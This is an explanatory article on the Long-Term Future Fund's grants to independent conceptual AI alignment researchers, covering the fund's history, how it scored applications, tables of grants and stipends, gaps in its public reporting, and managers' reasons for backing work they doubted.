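# Long-Term Future Fund grants to independent conceptual alignment researchers

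## The fund and the research it backed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and made mostly small grants to people trying to lower the risk of global catastrophes, especially those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. It opened in 2017 and closed in 2026. EA Funds, the donation platform that housed it, counted more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $43,000. Much of the money went to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and some of that went to people whose work consisted of arguments and theorems about what an agent or a goal is. Many of them were independent researchers, who lived on personal grants and had no employer or university post for the work.

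### From organisations to individuals

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. In early 2017, CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* proposed four funds in which experts would choose charities for donors who lacked the time to compare them. All the first managers worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. CEA chose them because it reasoned that, at worst, a donor's money would add to what Open Philanthropy already spent, which would still be a good result. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy ran the long-term fund alone. EA Funds reported that donors had given it $118,342 by April 2017.

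Beckstead gave mostly to established organisations. In his last round, in August 2018, he divided $917,002 of the fund's money among four of them. The largest share, $488,994, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical work on alignment. The others were the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and CEA itself. Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, suggested that the recipients use the money to save their employees' time, for instance through better electronics or childcare, because their work was much less constrained by funding than before. This comes close to admitting that more money would produce little research that these organisations couldn't already afford.

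In autumn 2018, CEA handed the fund to a team of five: Matt Fallshaw as chair, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. A CEA employee acknowledged that complaints from donors had prompted much of the change. Habryka worked on LessWrong, a web forum where much alignment theory first appeared, and later wrote some of the fund's most detailed explanations of its grants.

The new team's first round was small and cautious. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists $95,500 in grants, a little over half of it for MIRI and another nonprofit, Ought. More than 50 smaller projects had also applied at short notice, and the managers would have liked to give them about $250,000. They guessed that they could find $800,000 worth of such projects every year. Before the next round, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the public payout report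 for that round, lists $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients. Three organisations shared $250,000, and the other $625,150 went to projects under the names of eighteen individuals.

Nuño Sempere later tried to evaluate these rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, and called the fund at this point "a different, more active beast" than it had been under Beckstead. Readers attacked some of the grants harshly in the comments. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took public questions in December 2020, the head of EA Funds conceded that some of the April 2019 grants had not been good. In the same discussion, one of the managers complained that pressure towards safer grants had since greatly reduced the fund's expected value. Neither named specific grants, so an outsider cannot tell whether they disagreed about particular people or about how much failure such a fund should accept.

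In 2020 the fund's managers received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million, as Asya Bergal (2023) recalled in *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*. Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the three yearly rounds with applications at any time. Larger donors also came in, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gave $675,000, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) recorded in *July 2021*. After two big institutional grants at the end of 2021, Bergal expected that small donors would no longer be able to sustain the fund. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

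### How an application was judged

Applying took little effort by the standards of research funding. In the 2020 discussion, the fund's staff suggested spending one to four hours on the form and said further polishing would probably not help. The managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. The Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund, compared the two processes and put the LTFF's early rejection rate at 40%. The rate varied, and Bergal (2021), in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, counted 33 early rejections among 129 applications in one round.

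Each surviving application then went to a fund manager, who read it closely, often interviewed the applicant, and might look at earlier work, call references or consult an outside expert before writing a short assessment. Managers voted on a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact and negative numbers meant harm. They recommended the grant if the average reached a threshold, which was 2.5 in 2020. CEA had the final say because it held the money and was responsible for ensuring it was used legally. In April 2019 it refused one recommendation on legal grounds.

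Averaging scores can produce a different result from a majority vote. If five managers gave a proposal 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the mean would be 2.6 and the applicant would get the money, though three of the five scored the proposal below the bar. If four managers gave a project 4, 4, 4 and 3, but the fifth thought it dangerous and gave it −5, the mean would be 2.0 and the project would fail. So two enthusiasts could get an odd idea funded when their colleagues were indifferent, but this was much harder when a colleague expected harm. The rule favored abstract mathematics, which most people find harmless and many find useless. Its effect weakened as the fund grew. By 2023, Bergal wrote, usually only one manager examined an application, with the chair as a second reviewer.

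The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were volunteers in 2020, and even later most worked on the fund only three to ten hours a week. This was partly on principle. The fund's last lead explained in its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they wanted grantees to do. As a result, no manager had much time for any one applicant.

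### What it takes to say that a machine has a goal

Conceptual alignment researchers study what agency, goals, abstraction or safety are, using argument and mathematics more than experiments on AI models. One such question is what would have to be true of a machine for it to have a goal.

Every machine has a goal under the standard definition that economists and computer scientists use to make precise such claims as "a chess program wants to win". A utility function assigns a number to every possible course of events, and a machine has the goal which that function describes if it always acts to make the number as high as possible. For any machine, let π(*h*) be the action it performs after a history *h* of inputs and earlier actions. Let the function *U* assign 1 to every course of events in which each action is the one that π prescribes, and 0 to all the rest. The machine always scores 1,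 which is the maximum, so it perfectly maximises *U*. This is true of a chess program, a broken chess program, and a brick, whose only action is to do nothing. Knowing that an AI system has a goal in this sense therefore doesn't help an engineer predict what it will do next.

One might repair this by allowing only goals about how things end up, such as there being coffee in a cup, and testing whether the machine reaches them from many different starting points. The brick then fails because it stays where it is, but a marble in a bowl passes because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side. Perhaps the test should also include obstacles, since a small ridge stops the marble, while a competent coffee robot goes round a chair. That seems closer to what people mean by having a goal, but it makes having a goal a matter of degree, which depends on the tester's choice of starting points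 and obstacles, and the definition doesn't specify how to choose them.

The robot may also learn the wrong meaning of "coffee". Suppose engineers train it with a camera and reward it whenever the picture shows brown liquid in the cup. It may end up pursuing coffee or just a brown patch in the picture. Both goals lead to the same behavior throughout training, and the difference shows only when somebody leaves a brown marker pen near the lens. To tell which goal the robot has, a researcher needs an account of how its internal concepts correspond to human ones, if they do. Like any real machine, the robot is also part of the world it acts on, whereas textbook theory puts the agent outside its environment, sending actions in and getting observations back. The robot's owner can rewrite its program, the robot may be able to do so itself, and its memory is too small to hold a complete model of a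 world that contains it.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are, how they reason and choose, and how they can model a world of which they are part. Researchers often call such work deconfusion, which means making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about before anyone builds a solution on it. The term was in ordinary use at the LTFF by the spring of 2019, when Zhu applied it to three grantees in the payout report that EA Funds published. One of them hoped to prove what a given system can and cannot represent. Zhu gave the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose "thoughts" can include board patterns and future moves but not a plan to take over anything. An engineer can see that by intuition for AlphaGo, but the grantee wanted a proof that would still hold where intuition fails.

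People in the field also call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or tests of success. One theorist might look for the coffee robot's goal in its behaviour, another might look in its circuitry, and a sceptic might say that "goal" is the wrong concept for such machines. They have no experiment that all of them would accept as settling the matter. By contrast, someone with a new image-recognition method can run it on the same pictures as everybody else and report a score.

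When CEA announced the new managers in 2018, a commenter argued that only researchers with a track record in a field can responsibly judge grants in it, just as nobody would fund a vaccine merely because they liked its aim. Fallshaw answered that the team had connections on several continents and would consult experts where it lacked knowledge. The vaccine comparison assumes that experts in a field share a standard, and those in alignment theory didn't. The worry still applies, though, because a generalist with a few hours a week is hardly better placed to judge grants than specialists who disagree about what progress looks like.

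### Who else might have paid

Somebody who wanted to spend 2019 on questions like these had few sources of funding. MIRI employed some people to do it. Universities paid for other work. Alex Turner, one of the April 2019 grantees, was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching, and he applied to the LTFF so that he could spend those terms on alignment. Doctoral programmes in AI had also become so competitive that, as one fund manager said in the 2020 discussion, they were rejecting extremely talented applicants who would have received offers a few years before. Public research agencies mostly pay institutions, so researchers without an institution were left out.

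AI companies and safety organisations had few jobs. The same manager guessed that most such organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year and still mentor newcomers properly. Managers also pointed out that employers avoid risky hires because firing people damages morale. A theorist who may produce nothing for two years is a very risky hire, and a company that builds AI models has more obvious uses for the money.

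Large foundations had the money but seldom made grants small enough for individual researchers. Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, and many private donors disliked giving to individuals because they lost the tax deduction. CEA had set up the legal arrangements to make such gifts deductible. Turner's grant was $30,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's usual minimum. The fund's managers had an interest in describing a gap that they filled, but Open Philanthropy's later funding supports their account. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, put Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's income up to then at about 40%, so the foundation was in effect paying for small grants through the fund.

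Not all the managers thought that independent researchers were the ideal way to fill the gap. One suspected that most of them would get more done inside an organisation, and held them to a higher standard. Others thought the incentives in academia and industry were bad enough that a researcher might do better outside both.

The managers still had to score proposals in a field without tests. A manager who takes an inside view judges from their own model of whether the idea will work. Given a new definition of goals, they would apply it to the marble and the brick and see where it fails. A manager who takes an outside view looks instead at the applicant's track record, the references, and how comparable cases turned out. In practice the managers mixed the two. One said in 2020 that, for people with doctorates in other technical subjects, they checked how impressive the earlier work was by the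 standards of its own field, what the references said, and whether the proposal made sense. A mistaken inside view can survive for years in agent foundations because the field lacks quick experiments that would correct it.

The payoff horizon of research is the time it takes, once funded, to make a practical difference. Before a definition of goals could make one, somebody would have to find a definition that survives the counterexamples, turn it into a measurement that runs on an actual neural network, and get an AI company to act on the results. Whether that is too slow depends on timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI able to transform or endanger the world will exist. A grant with a payoff horizon of fifteen years is a reasonable bet for someone who expects such AI in forty years, but very hard to justify for someone who expects it in eight.

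## Who received the grants, for what and how much

Between April 2019 and March 2024, the LTFF made 38 grants for conceptual alignment research, worth about $1.9 million, or roughly 7.5% of the money it granted in those years. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, received almost a quarter of the $1.9 million. These figures come from adding up the grants in the fund's eleven payout reports for the period, and they depend on which grants count as conceptual.

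### Which grants count

A grant counts if it went to a person or small team and its stated purpose was mainly to work out, by argument or mathematics, what agency, goals, abstraction, optimisation or safety are. Recipients can be doctoral students or independent researchers. Grants to organisations such as MIRI do not count, nor do grants for workshops, training programmes or experiments on AI models. The many grants described only as "alignment research" or time to learn the subject are also excluded, because those descriptions could cover almost anything.

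Most stated purposes are one or two sentences that the applicant wrote on the form, so the rule sorts people by what they said they would do. Some grants are still hard to classify. Logan Strohl received $80,000 three times to develop a method of patient observation for fields that have no theories yet. The method might help someone who studies agency, but it isn't a study of agency. Alex Turner's later grants mix theory with experiments on trained networks. The table below marks both sets of grants as borderline, and the $1.9 million excludes them.

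### What the grantees proposed to do

The first four conceptual grants, in April 2019, were for $30,000 each. Three funded work that Alex Zhu called deconfusion. Anand Srinivasan wanted proofs of what a given AI system can represent. Nikhil Kunapuli hoped to learn from biology how a machine could try new behaviour safely. A genome contains tens of thousands of interacting genes and an ecosystem billions of organisms, yet most mutations neither kill their host nor bring down the ecosystem. David Girardo was looking for the basic terms for describing abstractions built on other abstractions. The fourth grant went to Turner, who, as EA Funds reported, wanted an equation for how much an agent changes its surroundings, so that a machine told to make paperclips would stop after a few thousand.

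The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report (2019) lists two more recipients. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student at MIT, wanted better mathematics for describing a complex system at several scales. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposed to study self-reference, which becomes a problem when a system has to reason about itself.

In the next report Habryka (2019) recorded Wentworth's first grant and one to Daniel Demski, who was finishing a joint paper on why a rational agent should have probabilities and utilities at all. The argument starts with an agent that has preferences among its actions in each possible world, taken separately. If those preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which among other things forbid preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then a utility function can represent them in each world. The next step compares actions across worlds using only Pareto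 improvements, which make things better in some world and worse in none. A result called the complete class theorem then implies, roughly, that an agent which never passes up such an improvement acts as if it had given each world a probability and were maximising its expected utility. The argument therefore doesn't need to assume probabilities at the start. Demski expected that he could drop one or more of the axioms and still reach the same conclusion.

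Turner's second grant, listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), was for finding out when and why proposed AI designs seek power. The fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists the first large grants, which were $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of AI and its alignment, and up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo's doctorate. Ngo planned to examine the analogy between human intelligence and future AI, which he thought most beliefs about future AI relied on. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists further grants to Wentworth and Turner, and one to Adam Shimi, a computer scientist who wanted to formalise what it means for a system to be directed at a goal.

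From 2022 the entries become shorter and more numerous. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants paid over sixteen months, most of them in a single line each. The report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues does the same for the eleven months to March 2024. Wentworth's two largest grants were $180,000 in September 2022, listed in the first report, and $200,000 in January 2024, listed in the second.

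In the table, dates before 2022 are those of the payout report. Later dates give the month of the decision, if the fund stated it. A dash means the fund did not state a length.

| Grantee | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Length | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Apr 2019 | $30,000 | Thesis on limiting an agent's impact and keeping it correctable | One or more terms | Yes |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | Apr 2019 | $30,000 | Safe exploration and robustness, studied through biology | – | Yes |
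| Anand Srinivasan | Apr 2019 | $30,000 | Proofs of what AI systems can represent | – | Yes |
| David Girardo | Apr 2019 | $30,000 | Basic terms for layered abstractions | – | Yes |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Aug 2019 | $30,000 | Self-reference, using category theory | About 18 months | Yes |
| Alexander Siegenfeld | Aug 2019 | $20,000 | Properties of complex systems | – | Yes |
| John Wentworth | Nov 2019 | $30,000 | Theory of abstraction for agents inside their world | – | Yes |
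| Daniel Demski | Nov 2019 | $30,000 | Agent foundations | – | Yes |
| Alex Turner | Sep 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power | – | Yes |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Nov 2020 | $100,000 | Mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment | – | Yes |
| Richard Ngo | Nov 2020 | Up to $150,000 | Doctorate on the analogy between human and artificial intelligence | 3 years | Yes |
| John Wentworth | May 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | – | Yes |
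| Alex Turner | May 2021 | $30,000 | Formalising how to avoid side effects | – | Yes |
| Adam Shimi | May 2021 | $60,000 | Alignment research, including goal-directedness | 1 year | Yes |
| Logan Strohl | May 2021 | $80,000 | Investigative method for fields without theories | – | Borderline |
| John Wentworth | Dec 2021 | $50,000 | General research | 6 months | No: private funder |
| Adam Shimi | Dec 2021 | $17,355 | Top-up to the earlier grant | – | Yes |
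| Aysajan Eziz | Dec 2021 | $45,000 | Apprenticeship with Wentworth | 9 months | Borderline |
| Alex Turner | 2022 | $31,500 | Supplement to a research fellowship | 12 months | Borderline |
| Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin | May 2022 | $125,000 | Origins of modularity in neural networks | – | Yes |
| Logan Strohl | May 2022 | $80,000 | Patient and direct observation | – | Borderline |
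| Steve Petersen | Aug 2022 | $20,815 | The foundational issue of agency | – | Yes |
| John Wentworth | Sep 2022 | $180,000 | Applications of natural abstraction | 1 year | Yes |
| David Hahnemann, Luan Ademi | Sep 2022 | $26,342 | Modularity | 6 months | Yes |
| Logan Smith | Sep 2022 | $40,000 | Shard theory | 6 months | Yes |
| David Udell | Oct 2022 | $100,000 | Conceptual research with Turner's shard theory team | 1 year | Yes |
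| Daniel Herrmann | Oct 2022 | $64,000 | Doctorate on agents embedded in their world | – | Yes |
| Matthias Georg Mayer | Nov 2022 | $24,000 | Finding meaningful concepts in computational systems | 6 months | Yes |
| Johannes C. Mayer | Nov 2022 | $24,000 | Making "goals" and "wanting" precise | 6 months | Yes |
| Zhengbo Xiang | Jan 2023 | $30,000 | Research agenda on corrigibility | 18 months | Yes |
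| Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague | Jan 2023 | $72,560 | Formal accounts of modularity | 6 months | Yes |
| Alex Altair | Feb 2023 | $8,000 | A framework of optimisation | – | Yes |
| Tamsin Leake | Feb 2023 | $30,000 | Formal alignment and agent foundations | 6 months | Yes |
| Matt MacDermott | Mar 2023 | $24,000 | Agent foundations | 3 months | Yes |
| Andrey Tumas | Mar 2023 | $30,000 | Theory of making an AI's world model readable | 4 months | Yes |
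| Alex Turner and team | Mar 2023 | $115,411 | Changing motivations inside a trained network | – | Borderline |
| Alfred Harwood | Apr 2023 | $11,000 | Geometric rationality and decision theory | 6 months | Yes |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Apr 2023 | $100,000 | Learning-theoretic alignment research | 2 years | Yes |
| Alex Turner | Apr 2023 | $220,000 | Shard theory and interpretability | 1 year | Borderline |
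| Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin (two grants) | May 2023 | $64,002 | Formal accounts of modularity | 4 months | Yes |
| Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas (two grants) | Oct 2023 | $29,760 | What happens when a system optimises a flawed measure | Past work | Yes |
| Cole Wyeth | Nov 2023 | $50,000 | Doctorate extending AIXI, an idealised agent, to agents that reason about themselves | 1 year | Yes |
| John Wentworth | Jan 2024 | $200,000 | Natural abstractions, tested through products | 1 year | Yes |
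| Logan Strohl | Jan 2024 | $80,000 | Materials teaching the investigative method | 1 year | Borderline |

Nearly every grantee in 2019 had their own project, but by 2022 several were working on one another's ideas. The grants to Smith, Udell and Turner involved shard theory, an account of how a system's values form out of the rewards it receives in training. Five grants totalling about $288,000 concerned modularity, the tendency of some networks to divide into partly separate parts. Some of this overlap came from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Bergal and colleagues recorded $316,000 for MATS in June 2022, when Wentworth was one of its mentors, and MacDermott's grant paid for an extension of work begun there. The counting rule excludes funding for the programme itself, so the fund probably spent somewhat more on developing conceptual researchers than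 the table shows.

### The share of the fund's money

Dividing the counted grants by the total of all the grants in the same payout reports gives these shares:

| Period | Conceptual | All grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, from April | $230,000 | $1,756,847 | 13.1% |
| 2020 | $280,000 | $1,387,200 | 20.2% |
| 2021 | $142,355 | $4,714,841 | 3.0% |
| Jan 2022 to Apr 2023 | $909,717 | $12,160,000 | 7.5% |
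| May 2023 to Mar 2024 | $343,762 | $5,363,105 | 6.4% |
| Total | $1,905,834 | $25,381,993 | 7.5% |

Some of the table's totals required judgment. Habryka's report gives both $466,000 and $471,000 for November 2019, and its individual grants add up to the lower figure. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) gives a total of just over $488,000, which the table rounds down. It adds nothing to the conceptual column. For the last two periods, the table uses the amounts paid out, which were lower than the managers recommended.

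Funding for Ngo's doctorate makes up about half of the 2020 figure, so the fund's preference for theory probably didn't change as sharply as the percentages did. Over the whole period, its dollar spending on theory rose, but its spending on other work rose faster. In April 2022 it gave the Centre for the Governance of AI a single grant of $401,537, nearly as much as the $445,000 it paid Wentworth in total.

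A looser count adds sixteen grants worth $978,844. They include Strohl's three, Turner's three from 2022 and 2023, and Eziz's apprenticeship. Six more were for theoretical projects that were borderline under the rule, such as Charlie Steiner's $50,000 for research on value learning, and the last three were small grants partly for study or writing. Including all sixteen raises the share to about 11%. The stricter count is 5.4% of the just under $35 million that the fund gave over its whole life. That is a minimum, because it leaves out any conceptual grants after March 2024.

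Donors could easily have thought the share was larger. When EA Funds surveyed them in 2020, some said the number of AI grants had surprised them, and others wanted more money to go to established institutions. The payout reports probably added to the impression, because the managers wrote at length about unusual individuals but often wrote only a few lines about grants such as a new laptop for a doctoral student.

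### From $30,000 to $200,000

Seven of the eight conceptual grants in 2019 were for $30,000. Gietelink Oldenziel's was meant to last about a year and a half, or about $20,000 a year. Wentworth received $50,000 for six months at the end of 2021, equivalent to $100,000 a year. He then received $180,000 for a year and, in January 2024, $200,000. Turner's approved stipend for 2023 was $220,000. Part of the increase in grant size may reflect longer periods of work, since the fund never stated how long Wentworth's first two grants were meant to last.

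By 2023 the managers' rule of thumb was to offer about 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in a company, which Habryka called "industry stipend minus 30%". He wanted stipends high enough to keep good researchers from leaving for industry, but low enough to deter people who might want a grant because nobody would supervise them closely. He also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, since they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

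The basic rule gives $175,000 to a researcher who could earn $250,000 at a technology company, or $210,000 to $245,000 after adding 20–40% for self-employment. The fund didn't publish the salaries it used for comparison, but Turner's $220,000 would be consistent with a salary of $250,000. Wentworth's $180,000 is 70% of about $257,000, well below the $400,000 or more that the fund said some grantees could have earned at AI companies.

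The amount an applicant requested mattered a great deal. Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, said that a manager would compare the request with 70% of industry pay where the applicant lived and accept it if the two were close. If they weren't, the manager was more likely to lower a high request than to raise a low one. This helps explain why people doing similar work received such different pay. In January 2023 Xiang received $30,000 for eighteen months, or $20,000 a year, and three months later the fund approved eleven times that rate for Turner. Leake's grant came to $60,000 a year and MacDermott's to $96,000. Kosoy's second grant was $50,000 a year, which covered half her stipend, and MIRI paid the other half.

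Xiang and Turner had very different track records, so paying them equally would have been odd. Still, mostly accepting modest requests favors applicants who know how much to ask for. It also raised the amount the fund spent on each researcher. In 2019 the fund spent $230,000 on eight theorists, and in January 2024 it spent $200,000 on one. In 2023 Habryka was unsure whether stipends should come down again, since many good projects could no longer get funding at the old rates.

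### What the public record leaves out

The fund made its first anonymous grant in November 2020, to a doctoral student in technical AI safety, and asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher outside the fund, to check the decision. In July 2021, Bergal and colleagues announced that public reports were now optional for all grantees. Over the sixteen months to April 2023, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million asked to be left out of the public reports. In the next eleven months, 13 more who received a total of $529,819 asked to be left out, and another 25 were listed without their names. Linch Zhang, who wrote most of the later report, had come to like anonymity less. He suspected that some people wanted it only because having a public funder can be annoying.

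People outside the fund can't tell how much of this money went to theory. Even if every withheld grant in those two reports had been conceptual, which is very unlikely, the stricter share would only double, to about 15%. Anonymous entries are also hard to classify. In late 2021, one person with a strong record in alignment received $90,000 for six months, the same yearly rate Wentworth received a year later, but the entry doesn't give the research topic.

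Some of the money listed in the reports did not come from the fund or may not have reached the grantee. The reports include Wentworth's $50,000 grant from December 2021, but the Long-Term Future Fund had referred it to a private funder because such open-ended research might fall outside what a charity could support. In the same period, grantees withdrew from three approved grants worth $102,000. Zhang and colleagues counted 159 accepted applications but 141 payments, a difference of $927,445. Turner's $220,000 grant had been approved but not paid when the April 2023 report appeared, and the next report doesn't show whether he received it.

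The reports also contain errors. The 2023 account of Turner's earlier funding omits his first grant, from 2019, but includes $31,500 from 2022 that the same report's main table doesn't list under his name. The report also gives the cost of an unrelated retreat as $54,543 in one place and $72,000 in another. Errors of this size hardly affect the fund's overall share, but they matter to anyone trying to work out how much a particular person received.

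The largest gap comes after spring 2024, when the itemised reports stop. Subtracting the $25.4 million in the table and about $1 million from before April 2019 from the fund's lifetime total leaves roughly $8.5 million, almost a quarter of everything it gave. A later post on CEA's forum described grants that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected, but it fictionalised them to protect the applicants. The fund's closing announcement lists no grants.

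Reporting had been slow for years. The report on late 2021 came out in August 2022, more than seven months after that period ended. Parikh said then that writing reports took time away from making grants, and that the fund had less need to explain itself to the public because so much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. EA Funds also kept a public database of grants, but he preferred explaining grants to listing them. If conceptual work kept its share from the last reported period, it received about another half a million dollars after March 2024, and no payout report gives the reasons for those grants.

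## Why fund managers backed people whose ideas they doubted

The managers published their reasons for many of the earlier grants, and in several cases they doubted the research they were funding. Oliver Habryka thought Alex Turner's first project was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment, but recommended the grant anyway. He also backed Vanessa Kosoy without having engaged much with her theory. Evan Hubinger, who assessed John Wentworth in 2021, liked his project but wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't liked it.

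These explanations come from managers defending their own decisions. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, so there is little public record of the views of colleagues who scored it low. By 2021, managers were also showing their write-ups to grantees before publication. But Habryka said in 2019 that he tried to give his actual reasons, even when others would have been easier to defend. This is fairly believable, because he chose to publish doubts that critics of the fund could use against it.

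### A sort of tenure

In early 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund was trying out guest managers under close supervision, and Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, was one of three. In the fund's May report, he argued that researchers who had done good work should get "a sort of tenure", so that they would feel comfortable pursuing what excited them even if others saw little in it.

One assumption behind the argument is that good past work predicts good future work, including work whose value other people can't see yet. Another is that researchers who need a funder's approval will drift towards what the funder likes, and choose worse problems as a result. Adam Gleave, a regular manager and a doctoral student in AI safety, had said in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session that he found it surprisingly hard to change what researchers work on, because they tend to be driven by their own interest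 in a problem. If so, a funder's taste mostly affects who gets to work at all, and has less effect on what they work on. There would still be a case for tenure, but more because it keeps good people in the field than because it frees them to choose their topics.

University tenure follows years of publication and letters from outside scholars and usually lasts until retirement, whereas Wentworth got $35,000 with no promise of more. Gleave had said that renewals faced a higher bar than first grants, because a funder that expects many projects to fail has to stop funding the ones that clearly are failing. Hubinger and Gleave could both be right if the managers judged renewals on the quality of the work, regardless of whether they liked its direction. But in a field without agreed tests, it's hard to judge the quality of work separately from its direction.

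Wentworth's grant is a poor test of the argument because he didn't need that argument to get funded. "Alignment By Default", Hubinger's favourite of his essays, argues that the concepts people use may be such natural features of the world that any trained model would learn similar ones, so a model might turn out aligned without much special effort. Hubinger found the plan to test this very exciting on his inside view, and thought that a better understanding of abstraction would help researchers see how models work internally. He didn't expect the results to change his own mind much about alignment by default. Four of the six managers gave the application the maximum score, one scored it lower and one gave no score. If the scale and threshold from 2020 still applied, the four top marks would have secured the grant even if the fifth manager had voted −5, because the mean would have been 3 and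 the threshold was 2.5.

The argument mattered more in the case of David Reber, who asked for $3,273 to build a demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen and colleagues had designed on paper. Hubinger suspected that the design's safety guarantees would break in deep learning, where engineers choose the data and the training objective but can't really control what sort of agent results. He supported the grant anyway, largely because Cohen had a strong record and was keen to work with Reber. He also thought Reber would learn a good deal, and the small sum lowered the bar a little. Extending the trust Cohen had earned to a collaborator was generous, but the fund was risking little money.

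Habryka used much the same reasoning for a larger grant in that round, $80,000 to the policy researcher David Manheim for a group that was mapping the uncertainties behind different AI risks. Habryka had written in 2019 that he wasn't excited about Manheim's specific project but trusted Manheim's sense of which projects were worth doing. In 2021 he had seen nothing to weaken that trust, though he found the new proposal rather vague for such a large team.

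None of the managers knew Marc-Everin Carauleanu when he asked for $2,491 to study how altruism evolved in humans, and he got it mainly because Hubinger found the question exciting. Under a tenure rule, newcomers without a record need ideas that a manager likes, and can pursue ideas that no manager likes only once they are established. The rule would therefore favor people whose early ideas happened to suit the managers. Turner is an exception, because Habryka doubted his direction from the beginning.

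### How Turner worked, and on what

In 2019, Habryka endorsed Turner's way of working. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them publicly on LessWrong, and asked other users what he should study. He began trying to solve open problems before he had finished his reading list, and he soon had new results on impact measures, the kind of equations he wanted to develop with his first grant. Some of that work involved DeepMind's safety team. Habryka wanted many more people to enter the field this way.

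He was much less keen on impact measures themselves, and several researchers he had talked to agreed with him. He saw some risk that a grant might do harm by drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions" into the field. But other people whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work, and he called their endorsement a necessary part of the grant. Without it, he would probably have recommended less money or none.

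By September 2020 he was more confident that Turner saw the philosophical problems, admired the effort Turner put into explaining his ideas, and was more open to the idea that impact measures might yield something. He also argued that a promising approach many people doubt is generally a better thing to pursue than one already known to be good, because somebody else will probably pursue the good one anyway.

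The value of a grant depends on both the approach's chance of success and the chance that somebody else would do the same work anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a popular approach has a 20% chance of producing something useful and a 90% chance of being pursued without the grant. Funding it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a useful result. Funding an unpopular approach with a 5% chance of success, and only a 20% chance that anyone else would try it, adds 4 points. If the unpopular approach's chance of success were 2% instead, funding it would add 1.6 points, less than funding the popular one.

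It therefore matters why people are sceptical. If they have never looked closely at an approach, their lack of interest makes a grant more valuable, but if they have looked and found a flaw, their scepticism is a reason to lower the 5%. In 2021 Gleave raised a similar worry about doctoral students: the best ones can usually find money elsewhere, so a fund like this one sees a disproportionate number whom other funders have rejected. Habryka's argument covers only doubted approaches that are also promising, and he had relied on other people to tell him that Turner's was. Turner's work therefore had to be unpopular enough that nobody else would do it, yet popular enough that trusted researchers would vouch for it, and few proposals can meet both conditions.

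In the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka still disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research, including the theorems on power-seeking, and wasn't that excited about shard theory either. But he thought the Turner grants were "probably among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years". In his view, Turner had done high-quality work in the directions he chose, and had found more of interest there than Habryka expected anyone to find. Habryka argued that funders should be keener to reward research that proves them partly wrong than research whose effects they could have predicted.

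This reasoning has some merit, because a surprising result can improve a manager's later decisions as well as the field. But a manager who expects an approach to be fruitless is easy to surprise. Habryka said he lacked the space to explain how Turner's research had changed his views, so readers can't tell whether he had gone from thinking it useless to thinking it slightly useful, or much further. He also deeply regretted the formal, academic presentation of the power-seeking theorems, which had led people to read too much into them. *Alexander Turner*, a short public summary of the 2023 grant, gives more conventional reasons: Turner's excellent track record, the promising researchers he had mentored, and what he could have earned in the private sector.

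### A method for fields without methods

Habryka's interest in how people work also explains his support for Logan Strohl, who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality. In his experience, people who tried to think about alignment found nearly all its open problems too big and ill-defined to make progress on. Many established sciences seem to have started out this way. He concluded in 2021 that learning how to approach such problems was a more serious bottleneck than recruiting, since additional researchers were struggling to find anything useful to do and most people in the field had trouble building on each other's work.

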